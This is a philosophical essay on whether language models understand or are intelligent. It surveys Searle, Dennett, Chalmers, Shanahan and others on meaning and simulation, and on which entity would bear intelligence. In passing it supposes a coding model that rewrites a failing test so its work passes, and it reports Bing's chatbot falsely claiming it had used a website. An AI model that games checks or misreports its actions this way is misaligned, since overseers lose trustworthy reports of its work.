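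This argument relies on an analogy in which natural selection is to people what the sleeper is to the robot. The analogy fails in one important respect, because derived meaning comes from someone's thoughts, and neither genes nor natural selection have any. Dennett admits that it is awkward to derive real meaning from something that has meaning only in a manner of speaking. A believer in original meaning can therefore say that original meaning began with evolution.

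But this answer doesn't help the type-error argument. If a process without thoughts can produce original meaning, an automatic training procedure might too. The vending machine's owners decide what it detects. People choose a network's training data and objective, but nobody decides what the numbers inside it will stand for. For example, researchers had to discover that Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of Othello moves, recorded discs as "mine" and "yours".

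Fred Dretske, one of the philosophers Dennett was criticising, came close to this view. He believed that engineers could build a machine that acquired original meaning by learning, but not one that had it when first switched on. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken, and asked whether anything marks the end of the learning period. Language models have something like this line, because their weights stop changing when training ends. But developers choose when to end training, often for reasons of cost, so the line may be no less arbitrary than the one Fodor had in mind.

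### Meaning without contact

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word can have meaning without being connected to a thing. "Perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing, yet people understand it. Even "postage stamp" gets most of its meaning from its relations to paying, letters and delivery. People would recognise a stamp made of clear glass, or one bigger than a house for very large parcels, without having seen one before. On this theory, a word's meaning is mainly its conceptual role, or how the concept behind it relates to other concepts. In physics, "force" gets much of its meaning from the equation *f* = *ma*, which relates it to mass and acceleration, although few people could say what a force ultimately is.

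On this account, the octopus understands part of what "coconut" means but lacks other parts, such as what coconuts look like. Similarly, people who didn't know that water is H₂O still meant something by "water". Piantadosi and Hill think a model can recover conceptual roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text, much as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They cite evidence that models trained only on text arrange colour words in a way that matches important features of how colours are related.

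Their reply works only if meaning consists largely of such relations and the states inside a model are related in roughly the right way. They stress that checking the second condition takes experiments on the model's internal states. Pointing to the training data or the objective is not enough, so "it only predicts text" doesn't settle the matter.

The main objection is that the same relations can be found in too many things. An electronic AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, just as "A and B" is true only when both parts are true. But as Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out, the 1s and 0s could equally stand for bright and dim lamps or high and low voltages. They conclude that a model's "and" is meaningless because the sentences it joins are meaningless. For this word, their objection adds little, because it depends on having already shown that the sentences are meaningless.

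Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, allow that relations alone may be enough for words like "and", which don't refer to anything. For words like "coconut", they argue that something must tie at least part of the network of concepts to the actual world, because indefinitely many networks are coherent. This seems right. Conceptual role could explain how a model understands "prime number" or "contract", but it doesn't fully explain how a model could understand words for ordinary objects.

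### Belonging to a language community

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) argues that a word's history can connect it to what it refers to. The paper imagines a student, Luke, who has never heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a single sentence, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though the only thing he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone.

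Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. People who know almost nothing true about Einstein refer to him in the same way, and many people can use "elm" and "beech" to refer to different trees without being able to tell them apart. A model's training text also comes from this community of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that it is wrong to say models receive only form, because the words they receive already have a history of referring to things.

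This reply succeeds only if a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, which the paper leaves open. Belonging may require at least an unspoken intention to use words as others do. To show that isolation is no obstacle, Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and eventually writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out, so the case shows only that text can be a sufficient link to the world for someone who already has intentions. The theory also does little to explain names that nobody has used before, such as those Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to invent.

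Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that what a speaker says depends on what she intends. In their example, Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her statement is false, they argue, because she meant the animal, even though everyone else assumes she meant the cricket bat. Borrowing a name also takes an intention to use it for the same thing. Saul Kripke noted that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has no such intentions, so its outputs have only the "ersatz meaning" that readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them.

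They accept that people often have these intentions without thinking about them, but they require an internal state that corresponds to one meaning of the word and explains why the speaker uses it. They deny that a model can have such a state, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. But the list is the same only at the start of the calculation. The model's layers then revise it to fit the surrounding text, and what the model writes next depends on the revised list.

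Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a network of this type could just as well process proteins or a fish's brain activity, so it can't have information about what its data represent. But neurons in different parts of a human brain also work in broadly similar ways, and what they represent depends on their connections and what they have learned. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own standard, whether a model has the required states is an empirical question. Researchers could, for example, edit its activations from one kind of bat to the other halfway through a sentence and see whether the rest of the text changes to match. A positive result wouldn't show that the model intends to tell anyone anything, which they also require for communication.

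### Training that can make a statement false

If a base model repeats the myth that we use only ten per cent of our brains, and does so as often as people do in their writing, it makes no mistake by the standard of pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is a serious gap, because something can only represent the world if it can also misrepresent it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories in which a state must meet two conditions to have meaning. First, it must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use that information. Second, its history must give it a function that it can fail to perform. For example, evolution selected some neurons in the visual system to detect edges, so they misrepresent when they fire and no edge is there. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet the first condition through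 people's testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, but they can still talk about it.

For the second condition, they rely mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. When raters reward true answers and penalise false ones, the model acquires the function of stating facts, so a false answer is a failure by the standard that shaped the model. Adding a camera doesn't have this effect by itself. They imagine a model trained to predict recordings of everything millions of people have seen, heard and done in their lives. It would have far richer data than a language model, but it would still only be predicting recordings.

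This reply works only if the feedback gives the model the function of saying what is true, and not just what raters accept. Raters who believe the myth about the brain will reward it. Dennett discusses a similar puzzle about frogs, which snap at lead pellets as well as flies. The signal from a frog's eye might mean "fly", which would make it wrong about the pellet, or "small dark moving thing", which would make it right. If raters are usually correct and developers want them to check facts, "true" seems a reasonable description of what training selects for, but it isn't the only one. The case is stronger when the reward depends on whether a program runs or a computer accepts a proof, because those results depend much less on anyone's opinion.

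Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that such a model understands anything. The neurons that detect edges represent edges without understanding them. So even if a model's states have meaning of their own, a defender of the type-error argument can still deny that the model understands, but not on the grounds that a representation means something only to its reader. In a 2022 survey cited by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of researchers in language processing thought that text alone could give a model some real understanding of language.

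### Simulated storms and simulated sums

The second support for step 2 is the claim that simulating a process is different from carrying it out. This claim doesn't depend on where meaning comes from. Searle points out that a simulated five-alarm fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, and that nobody could get milk by simulating the chemistry of lactation. He asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. Lin similarly warns researchers not to mistake models of the mind for the mind itself.

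A storm consists of moving air and water, and a computer simulating one produces neither. But a program that simulates a clerk adding 7 and 5 does the calculation itself, and the clerk's employer can put its output, 12, on an invoice. Similarly, a program that simulates a chess player makes moves that can win a game against a person. If a program simulates a mathematician and every step it writes is valid, the result is a proof.

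Whether a simulation can do the job of the real thing depends on whether the job requires something a computer can't deliver, such as rain, milk or moving blood. A simulated heart can't pump blood, but an artificial heart made of plastic and metal can, so the distinction isn't simply between natural and artificial things. Computers can deliver much of what people value in intelligence, such as answers, plans and explanations.

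A defender can deny that the computer really adds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, on the view that computers only simulate thought, even their calculation is "as-if". Searle himself credits his adding machine with "calculating capacities", but not with understanding. If the machine doesn't really calculate because "12" means nothing to it, the objection is about meaning again, and the comparison with storms adds nothing. If it does calculate, then a system can carry out a process without understanding it, and the defender has to show that intelligence isn't another such process.

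The answer depends on how we define intelligence. Legg and Hutter define it by what an agent achieves, so a simulation that achieves the same goals is equally intelligent. Searle is talking about understanding, which he considers a biological phenomenon, as likely to depend on particular chemistry as photosynthesis. If intelligence is like that, simulating it doesn't produce it, just as simulating a cow doesn't produce milk. The examples of the storm and the sum illustrate what follows from each definition, but they don't establish which one is right.

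Someone could also define intelligence by how a process is organised, so that an enormous table of stored answers wouldn't count but a brain rebuilt from other materials would. Searle rejects this too. He imagines a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes that copies every connection in a Chinese speaker's brain, and he finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. But the strangeness of that idea is weak evidence against it, because it is also hard to see how a mass of cells exchanging chemicals could understand Chinese, and we know that one can.

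In everyday use, "intelligent" is more like addition, which a computer actually performs, than like a storm, which it only simulates. People call a diagnosis or a move in Go intelligent without asking about the chemistry behind it. "Understanding" is harder to classify. If it means the ability to use information appropriately across different tasks, it is also like addition. If it means the feeling of grasping a story, which Searle said he would have with English stories but not with the Chinese ones in his thought experiment, his argument is about consciousness and doesn't show that a model can't be intelligent.

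The comparison with storms also works only if the model is simulating a thinker. That is plausible for a base model, which continues text in the style of the people who wrote it. But AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, not by imitating another player, so its play isn't a simulation that could lack something the original has.

### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith accepts that a simulated sum is a real sum, and his version of the objection doesn't require thought to be biological. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the calculation and pattern-matching that computers already do extremely well, and he includes machine learning in it. Judgment is deliberate thought that is committed to the world, in which the thinker takes responsibility for getting it right. Someone who judges treats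 their representations as answerable to the things they represent, and cares when the two disagree.

A navigation program might direct a driver onto a bridge that a flood has washed away. The program has reckoned correctly from its map and will keep recommending the bridge unless it receives new data. The driver sees the gap, stops, and treats the map as wrong, because the driver cares about the river, not the map. In Smith's view, a far more detailed map would not remove this difference.

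Unlike Smith, Fenoglio requires a thinker to have a position in a practice where people hold each other to account. But a castaway deciding which berries are safe can be badly wrong even with nobody to answer to. Smith's view explains why such a mistake matters and why the driver deserves a kind of credit that the atlas doesn't.

It is less clear that intelligence in general needs this commitment, since even a bored student can understand a proof. Commitment seems more important for deciding what to believe and do when one's representations may be wrong. Making such decisions is a large part of good sense but not the whole of intelligence.

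It is also unclear what would count as commitment in a machine. A coding model that can't get its program to pass a test might rewrite the test, treating the score as what matters. It would behave more like the driver at the bridge if it checked what the program is supposed to do, found that the test was wrong and reported the error. Developers can train for this second kind of behaviour, though a critic may suspect that the model has only learned a more elaborate way to score well. A model could come to have commitment if that means reliably putting the facts ahead of the score. If commitment also requires something to be at stake for the model, the critic needs a further argument that nothing could be at stake for it.

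## Which thing would be the intelligent one

When a coding model finds a mistake in its own test, "the model" could mean the file of weights, the weights together with the software that runs them in a loop, or the named assistant that usually presents the resulting text. A critic who says that "the model" can't be intelligent may be right about one of these and wrong about the others, so we need to know which one someone is calling intelligent.

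Suppose a user asks a chatbot why her program crashes, and the reply identifies the fault. The credit could go to:

- The weights, either as a file on a disk or as the mathematical function that the file specifies.
- A single run, in which a computer applies this function to the text so far and produces one reply.
- The conversation, a chain of runs that share a growing transcript.
- The character, in this case a patient assistant who says "I" and apologises for mistakes.
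- The whole system, which includes the weights, the software that runs them in a loop, and any tools.

Something can be true of the character in a chatbot's replies but false of the system that produces them. Schmidt (2023), in *You've never talked to a language model*, describes how people gave Microsoft's Bing chatbot an encoded message, and it sometimes replied that it had used a website to decode it. The system had not used a website. The website was part of the character's story, like the graveyard that Hamlet visits.

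### The weights

The type-error argument is most convincing when applied to the model file. The philosopher David Chalmers says in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that an abstract model doesn't speak, any more than long division does. Long division is a procedure, and the answer comes from the child who follows it.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, takes a similar view of what he calls the bare-bones model. He accepts that the model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. But he thinks it is "a profound category mistake" to confuse knowing that the word "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He points out that someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but there is no such thing as knowing that twinkle twinkle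 little.

Knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing a fact about the world, but a system that predicts words may have both kinds of knowledge. A geography teacher who completes a sentence about Rwanda uses what she knows about Africa to predict the word. Othello-GPT likewise used an internal representation of the board to predict the next token in a list of moves. Shanahan anticipated this reply and answered that no mechanism in a bare model can be sensitive to truth, because the model can't check its words against anything outside itself.

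That is a good reason to deny that a bare model has beliefs about today's weather, but a weaker reason to deny that it can reason, as Shanahan acknowledges. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and we can see that this follows without observing a squirgle. Since reasoning is a large part of intelligence, a model that lacks beliefs may still have much of what makes something intelligent.

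A more basic problem is that the file does nothing. A sleeping chess champion also does nothing and is still intelligent, but she is the one who will play tomorrow. When the file is used, a computer reads it and does the playing. The file is more like a musical score, which is silent even if every performance of it is loud.

However, people who call GPT-5 intelligent needn't be talking about a file. People also call the border collie an intelligent breed, although a breed has no brain. What they say is true if typical border collies are intelligent. If "GPT-5 is intelligent" works the same way, whether it is true depends on what happens when computers run the model. Legg and Hutter's formula likewise scores an abstract function by the results of following it.

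### A single run

A run is a physical event in which a computer does the work the file only specifies. In the example of the crashing program, one run takes in the user's message and produces the reply that identifies the fault. Identifying the fault takes some intelligence when a person does it, and a run is also the kind of thing that can do it well or badly.

The main limitation of a run is that it ends with the reply. If the user writes back that the fix didn't work, a new run has to deal with the problem. This doesn't show that a run achieves nothing, since a person who forgot everything after each remark could still solve a puzzle between remarks. But most of what people mean by intelligence, such as learning from a failed attempt or carrying out a plan, takes longer than a single run.

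Chalmers also rejects the computer itself as the intelligent thing, even though it still exists after the reply. As Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, each processor serves many users' chats, and a chat can move from one processor to another without the user noticing. The same computer could produce a tactful reply for one user and a rude reply for another at the same moment, so it would be a mistake to praise the computer for its tact.

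### A conversation with its own memory

Chalmers's preferred candidate is what he calls a thread, a series of runs in which each run after the first receives the previous run's transcript, including the latest exchange, as its context. The transcript thus serves as a memory. The hardware can change at every step. Even the model can change, for instance when a service sends an easy question to a smaller one, and the user still seems to be dealing with the same conversation partner.

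Such a thing is virtual but not imaginary. Chalmers compares it with the shopping cart on a retailer's website. Computers in several places may store the cart, but a customer who puts a book in it on Monday can find the book there on Friday.

Chalmers says that a thread has quasi-beliefs, but he doesn't claim that it has beliefs in the full sense. A system quasi-believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes this. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only to introduce a new word, which people can accept whatever their theory of belief. He admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover the floor.

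Congdon objects that this avoids the interesting question, because even a chatbot as simple as ELIZA could have quasi-desires. The objection is fair if the aim is to find out whether language models have minds. But the new word also shows where people disagree about intelligence. Suppose a system is "quasi-intelligent" if its behaviour can be interpreted as intelligent over a wide range of tasks. On Legg and Hutter's definition, which counts only results, any system that fits this description well enough is intelligent, and the prefix adds nothing. Searle would keep the prefix, because he thinks such behaviour could occur without any understanding. A critic who keeps the prefix therefore has to explain what a system that behaves this way could still lack.

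Congdon also doubts that threads are real units. Two different models could take turns choosing tokens, and he expects that the text would still make sense, though he hasn't tried it. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. But two mathematicians could write a proof by taking turns adding words, and if the proof worked, the pair would deserve the credit. Congdon's example shows only that a thread can have more than one contributor.

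### Laws of physics and the things they govern

In a single thread, the speaker may be a patient assistant for ten messages and a pirate for the next ten, so many writers conclude that the speaker is distinct from both the model and the thread. The most influential version of this view, the 2022 essay "Simulators" by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a language model to a law of physics.

One of the essay's examples is the Game of Life, a mathematical game on a grid of cells. A fixed rule turns each cell on or off at every step, depending on its neighbours. Some patterns of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, but the rule itself doesn't move. Janus argues that the model is likewise a rule, which turns one state of a text into the next, and that the characters are patterns the rule produces. Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

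A character's wrong answer doesn't show that the model couldn't have produced the right one, just as a student's failed algebra test doesn't show that the laws of physics are bad at algebra. In Andreas's example, the same model did worse without the careful Professor Smith.

Comparing a model's weights to the laws of physics doesn't help the type-error argument, because it doesn't show that a model is no more intelligent than gravity. The same laws of physics govern good and bad students, and a good student's ability is in her brain, whereas a character's ability at algebra is mostly in the weights. The prompt that sets up the character may be only a few words long, and no prompt describing a genius would have made GPT-2 prove a hard theorem. So although the character gives the answer, the ability to find it comes largely from the model.

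### The fictional Caesar

Schmidt calls it a "category error" to think there is an entity on the other side of a chat. His evidence is that a language model predicts both sides of the conversation but generates only one. If someone turned the board around in the middle of a chess game, two human players would be confused and probably play worse for a while, but two chess engines would carry on as before. Schmidt argues that the language model, like the engines, doesn't know which participant it is. In his view, the model isn't the chatbot, and the chatbot is a fictional character like Hamlet.

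Later training weakens this point, since developers train chatbots specifically to produce the assistant's side of the conversation. The chess engine example is also weaker than it seems. An engine has no loyalty to white or black but still beats people who do, so a system may be able to play well even if it isn't a participant and has no side.

Chiang, in *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*, an essay of June 2026, develops the comparison with fiction in three steps:

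1. Someone asks a model to write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan. However vivid the result, nobody thinks that the model has brought either man back.
2. They change the names to "a helpful AI chatbot" and "a user". The model writes this dialogue in the same way, so these characters are fictional too.
3. They stop the model whenever it is the user's turn, and a real person types instead. The person may now feel that she is talking to someone, but the chatbot is exactly as fictional as Caesar was.

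This argument about consciousness has some force, because changing the names seems too minor to create an inner life. But it doesn't show that there was no inner life before the change. 80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* objects that a deflationary description of an AI's calculations can't show that the AI isn't conscious, since one could describe a brain the same way.

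Comparing a chatbot to a fictional character fails as an argument about intelligence. A fictional chatbot can find the fault in a real program, which then works, whereas a fictional Caesar's conquest of Gaul has no effect on the real Gaul. A novel can call a proof brilliant without including it, but if the proof is on the page, someone or something had to come up with it. We credit Hamlet's jokes to Shakespeare, so if the chatbot is only a character, we should ask who or what its author is.

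Schmidt answers that the model is "the author of a character". This takes the intelligence away from the chatbot but gives it to the model, which the type-error argument was supposed to rule out. A defender of the argument can say instead that the real authors are the people who wrote the training text. But this repeats the comparison with libraries, which does not easily explain solutions that none of those people had found.

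Schmidt uses a scene from the film *Heist* (2001) to illustrate how a model writes clever characters. A thief, played by Gene Hackman, says that he isn't very smart and that he plans by imagining someone smarter and asking what that person would do. Schmidt can't imagine this working for people but thinks that language models do it all the time. The trick can work only if the model already has the ability and ordinary prompts don't bring it out.

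Chiang denies that language models are conscious or capable of moral reasoning, which is a narrower claim than denying that they are intelligent. He thinks moral reasoning requires emotions and a history of affecting others and being affected by them. He answers the objection that models appear to reason when they write code by saying that moral reasoning is different in kind. Someone could accept all this and still call a model an intelligent programmer.

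### Acting a part and becoming it

Shanahan and two co-authors proposed a gentler version of the comparison with fiction in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). If we think of a chatbot as playing a role, we can use everyday words such as "knows" and "thinks" about the role without ascribing to the model human characteristics that it lacks. Similarly, an actor playing a surgeon can discuss an operation on stage without being qualified to perform one.

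Chalmers thinks that some characters are realised and not merely acted, depending on how they came about. A prompt can make a model speak as Caesar temporarily, while many rounds of training can make an assistant character's dispositions the model's normal way of responding. *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious* describes such training at Anthropic, where an automated procedure checks the sentences of its model, Claude, against an 84-page "constitution" and updates the model to make them more consistent with it. Chiang calls this document a character sheet for a role-playing game. Chalmers's distinction suggests comparing Claude instead to someone whose job requires patience and who has behaved patiently for so many years that it would be odd to say he is only pretending.

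Acting also requires an actor who has a life apart from the role. The actor who plays the surgeon has her own opinions and knows that the blood isn't real. If nothing behind the assistant has different opinions, it is unclear what "only acting" means. For abilities, there is often no difference between acting and the real thing, just as simulating a sum is the same as doing it.

Congdon points out that a single instruction to act as a villain can reverse a model's apparent values. This is a good reason to doubt how deep a trained character goes, but a weaker reason to doubt the intelligence behind it, because a model playing a villain can usually still do algebra. An instruction can also make the user's patient assistant behave like a Python interpreter that outputs only code. The model then stops acting as a conversational partner but keeps most of its programming ability.

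### Whether the character is an illusion

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *AI Consciousness* (2025) that chatbots create the illusion of a companion who is present throughout a conversation. Each step is a separate processing event, and a conversation with ten steps might use ten data centres, the first in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the third in Texas. Many models also use different sub-networks, called experts, for different inputs. Only the text continues from one step to the next. Birch doesn't think this makes the speaker in the last step the same individual as the speaker in the first, any more than reading a patient's notes turns a new doctor into the previous one.

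Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that Birch is the one who has made a category error, by looking for the character inside the model. They think the character exists in the conversation, where the user and the model each keep predicting what the other will do. They also question the comparison with doctors. If the second doctor were an exact functional duplicate of the first, with the same memories and dispositions, we would probably say that the first doctor's mental life had continued. Two copies of the same weights with the same transcript are duplicates in this sense.

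Their positive argument applies Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of something than listing every detail. On their interpretationist view, a character has a mind if the best short description of its behaviour has to include what it believes and wants. They test this against two cases in which people talk as if there were an extra mind.

In the film *Cast Away* (2000), Chuck is stranded on an island and befriends a volleyball called Wilson. Physics explains everything Wilson does. Keeling and Street imagine that Chuck's brother joins him, and that each predicts Wilson's behaviour from its supposed beliefs without consulting the other. The brothers would have no reason to agree, because nothing the ball does could show either of them wrong. By contrast, two users who predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request can make the request and find out.

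The second case is a game of Dungeons & Dragons, in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her wish to keep order at court. But he can predict it equally well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her ideas about the queen. Keeling and Street deny that the queen has a mind of her own, because the explanation based on the players requires two minds instead of four and also covers what happens when a player breaks character.

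If the model were like Roberta, with a mind that explained the character's behaviour, the chatbot would be like the queen. Keeling and Street also deny that the model has such a mind. They cite evidence that, outside conversations between a user and an assistant, trained models behave much like base models and produce text that psychology does little to explain. They conclude that the character has a mind and the model doesn't, though the character is only a potential mind until a conversation brings it out. They exclude some simple cases, such as a model that produces a few clichés when given the instruction "You are a pirate", because the instruction explains the clichés well enough.

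Keeling and Street are more convincing about data centres. If a conversation would go the same way on one computer as on ten, the number of computers tells us little about what the character is like. But their conclusion is conditional on interpretationism and concerns beliefs, desires and intentions. Intelligence seems different from these, even on their own terms. They note that the queen might share Roberta's sense of humour. Characters that one model produces also share its abilities, and none can play better chess than the calculation that chooses its moves. We need to know about a character to predict what it will say about its favourite opening, but to predict whether it can find a forced win, we need to know about the model and how much calculation the system allows it.

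So the character may be the right thing to call "polite", "stubborn" or "fond of puns", but it only partly explains skill at mathematics. This problem doesn't usually arise when we describe people, because the same human being has both the personality and the ability.

### The system with tools

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan finds no category error in the idea that a whole dialogue system has beliefs. He says that BOT, his example of a simple question-answering system, has no beliefs because it can't use the word "true" in all the ways people do. This differs from his verdict on the bare model, because he treats BOT as the right sort of thing to have beliefs, though it can't do enough to have them.

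Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, arranges such systems as a ladder. At the bottom is the bare model, which is passive. Next is a simple chatbot, which replies to a user, so we can speak of its behaviour. Higher up are systems that accept images, then systems that fetch web pages or run code, and finally robots. He thinks the word "belief" needs fewer qualifications with each step up. His test is whether a system could find out, for example, whether a nearby pot is full of water. A simple chatbot can't go and look, but a robot could, and might then change what it says.

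SayCan, a robot system from 2022, shows how the parts can work together. When a user asks it to clean up a spill, the language model scores possible actions, such as finding a sponge, by how useful they would be. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to judge whether each action is currently possible, and the robot attempts the one with the best combined score. Shanahan was still cautious about SayCan, because its model had learned language from text alone and the robot did only a few simple things with it.

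He also regrets writing in the earlier paper that many tasks that demand intelligence in humans "can be reduced to" predicting the next token. He would now write "cast as", and he didn't mean to rule out describing language models as intelligent. He says he is interested in when it is appropriate to use certain words, not in what models are at the deepest level. His work therefore supports the type-error argument only at the bottom of the ladder. A coding agent can't inspect a pot, but it can look at a file, run a program, read the error message and revise its diagnosis, which puts it well above BOT.

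One could object that this view gives tools too much credit. A calculator lets a mathematician do more without making her more intelligent, and the same is true of many of a model's tools. But a tool that lets a system discover its own mistakes is different, because acting well on such discoveries is part of what we mean by intelligence.

### Brains and the people who have them

Philosophers had a similar dispute about human beings. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accused many neuroscientists of attributing to the brain what belongs only to the person, for example by writing that the brain believes, decides or interprets what the eyes send it. They argued that a brain neither sees nor is blind, and that it is people who see, though they need their brains to do it. They called the mistake of attributing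 to a part what belongs to the whole the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the branch of logic that deals with parts and wholes.

Bennett and Hacker objected in particular to the idea that the brain uses maps. Some researchers had compared the orderly layout of areas such as the visual cortex to the maps in an atlas. Bennett and Hacker argued that an atlas needs someone who can read it, and that there is no reader inside the skull.

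Dennett answered Bennett and Hacker in "Philosophy as Naive Anthropology". He agreed that a brain isn't a person and pointed out that he had drawn a similar distinction in 1969. But he thought that scientists who say parts of the brain do things very like guessing, deciding and jumping to conclusions are reporting a discovery, not misusing language. In his view, scientists can credit these parts with a limited kind of belief, with only some of what belief involves in a person, and then explain each part by simpler ones. The explanation isn't circular if the simplest parts need no intelligence.

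Neither view gives the type-error argument much support. If Dennett is right, a model could have some understanding even if it is only part of something larger. If Bennett and Hacker are right, calling the weights intelligent is a mistake, but it is the same mistake as calling a brain intelligent, and nobody infers from this that people aren't intelligent. Their principle is about which thing can properly be called intelligent, and it leaves open whether an AI system as a whole is.

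They would probably still have refused it. They relied on Wittgenstein's remark that we can apply words such as "sees" and "is conscious" only to living human beings and to what resembles them or behaves like them. Today's systems don't resemble human beings much, but by this standard, whether such words apply to an artificial system also depends partly on what it does.

### Whether a new bearer answers the argument

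Anyone who applies the word "intelligent" to a running system rather than to the model file concedes that the file isn't literally intelligent. This is a small concession, because few people who are impressed by a chatbot are impressed by the disk that stores it. Step 1 of the type-error argument, that a trained model is a representation, is also much less plausible when applied to the running system. A system that tests a program and repairs it may contain a map without being one, so the rule that maps can't understand doesn't apply to it.

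A defender may reply that attributing intelligence to the running system instead of the weights is a trick. The software that runs a model in a loop may be only a few dozen lines long. If the weights are only a map, how could so little code turn them into something intelligent?

A short program that opened an atlas at one page after another would never find a route. But an equally short loop running a capable model can repair software, so the weights must specify both a map and most of what it takes to use one, as they did in the taxi network that steered by its own map of Manhattan. The shortness of the loop is therefore evidence against step 1, even as a description of the file alone. A file can specify how to do something without doing it, in the way that a symphony's score, unlike a picture of the orchestra, specifies how to play the music.

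Defenders of the type-error argument have a better complaint if supporters of AI intelligence keep changing which thing they call intelligent. Supporters might point to the weights when they need a lasting ability, to the character when they need goals, and to the tools when they need contact with the world. These features don't make an intelligent thing unless one thing has them all.

The best single candidate is the running system over the course of one task. While the coding agent works on the crashing program, it has an aim, which came from the user, and a record of what it has tried. It can use what the weights contain, and it finds out whether its repairs work. It may last only an afternoon and remember nothing the next day, but neither a short life nor a bad memory makes the word "intelligent" inapplicable. If the agent makes a foolish mistake, it makes sense to call it foolish, as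 it would not for the number two or an atlas.

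## What performance can show

According to step 3 of the type-error argument, a coding agent that finds and repairs a fault doesn't thereby show intelligence, because better performance can't correct a mistake about what kind of thing a model is. But most people who call models intelligent infer this from what the models can do, as they would with a person.

### The case from behaviour

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, whose fields span philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, defend judging intelligence by performance and answer yes. Under their informal definition, a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They think we should judge whether machines understand in the same way we judge other people. We "infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving",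 without looking inside their heads (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. If a pupil solves a hundred unfamiliar algebra problems, she probably understands algebra, because luck and memory would explain her results much less well. No single problem proves it, but the evidence accumulates. As Johnson describes in an article for the authors' university, they sort the evidence into three tiers:

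- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues held that leading models had already met the first two. They didn't require the third, because almost no human would meet it. In a March 2025 test of the first, people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did actual humans.

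The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, compares defining intelligence in terms of tasks to defining gold as a yellow metal. A miner who used that definition couldn't show that he had found gold, because pyrite is yellow too. Likewise, Feser argues, a definition in terms of tasks can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation of it.

Feser is right that the definition doesn't settle the dispute, but a test can be good evidence even if we can't define the essence of what we're testing for, as long as an imitation would probably fail. Miners could tell gold from pyrite long before anyone knew what gold was made of, because gold dents when struck and pyrite shatters. Conversation is a poor test by this standard, since even ELIZA could fool people for a while, but harder tasks may be better.

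### Parrots, world models and oracles

Three of the objections that Chen and colleagues answer resemble parts of the type-error argument. One is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that recombines patterns from its training data without understanding them, and so must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that models do solve new mathematical problems and carry skills from one field to another. This is a good answer to anyone who predicted failure, but a defender of the type-error argument need not have predicted failure.

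Another objection is that models have no inner picture of the world. Chen and colleagues answer that having a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different, such as whether a dropped glass would have survived on carpet. Performance can show that a model meets this standard, so Searle would reject the standard. But it is harder to meet than it sounds. The taxi networks trained on the shortest routes gave excellent directions until someone changed the circumstances by forcing a detour.

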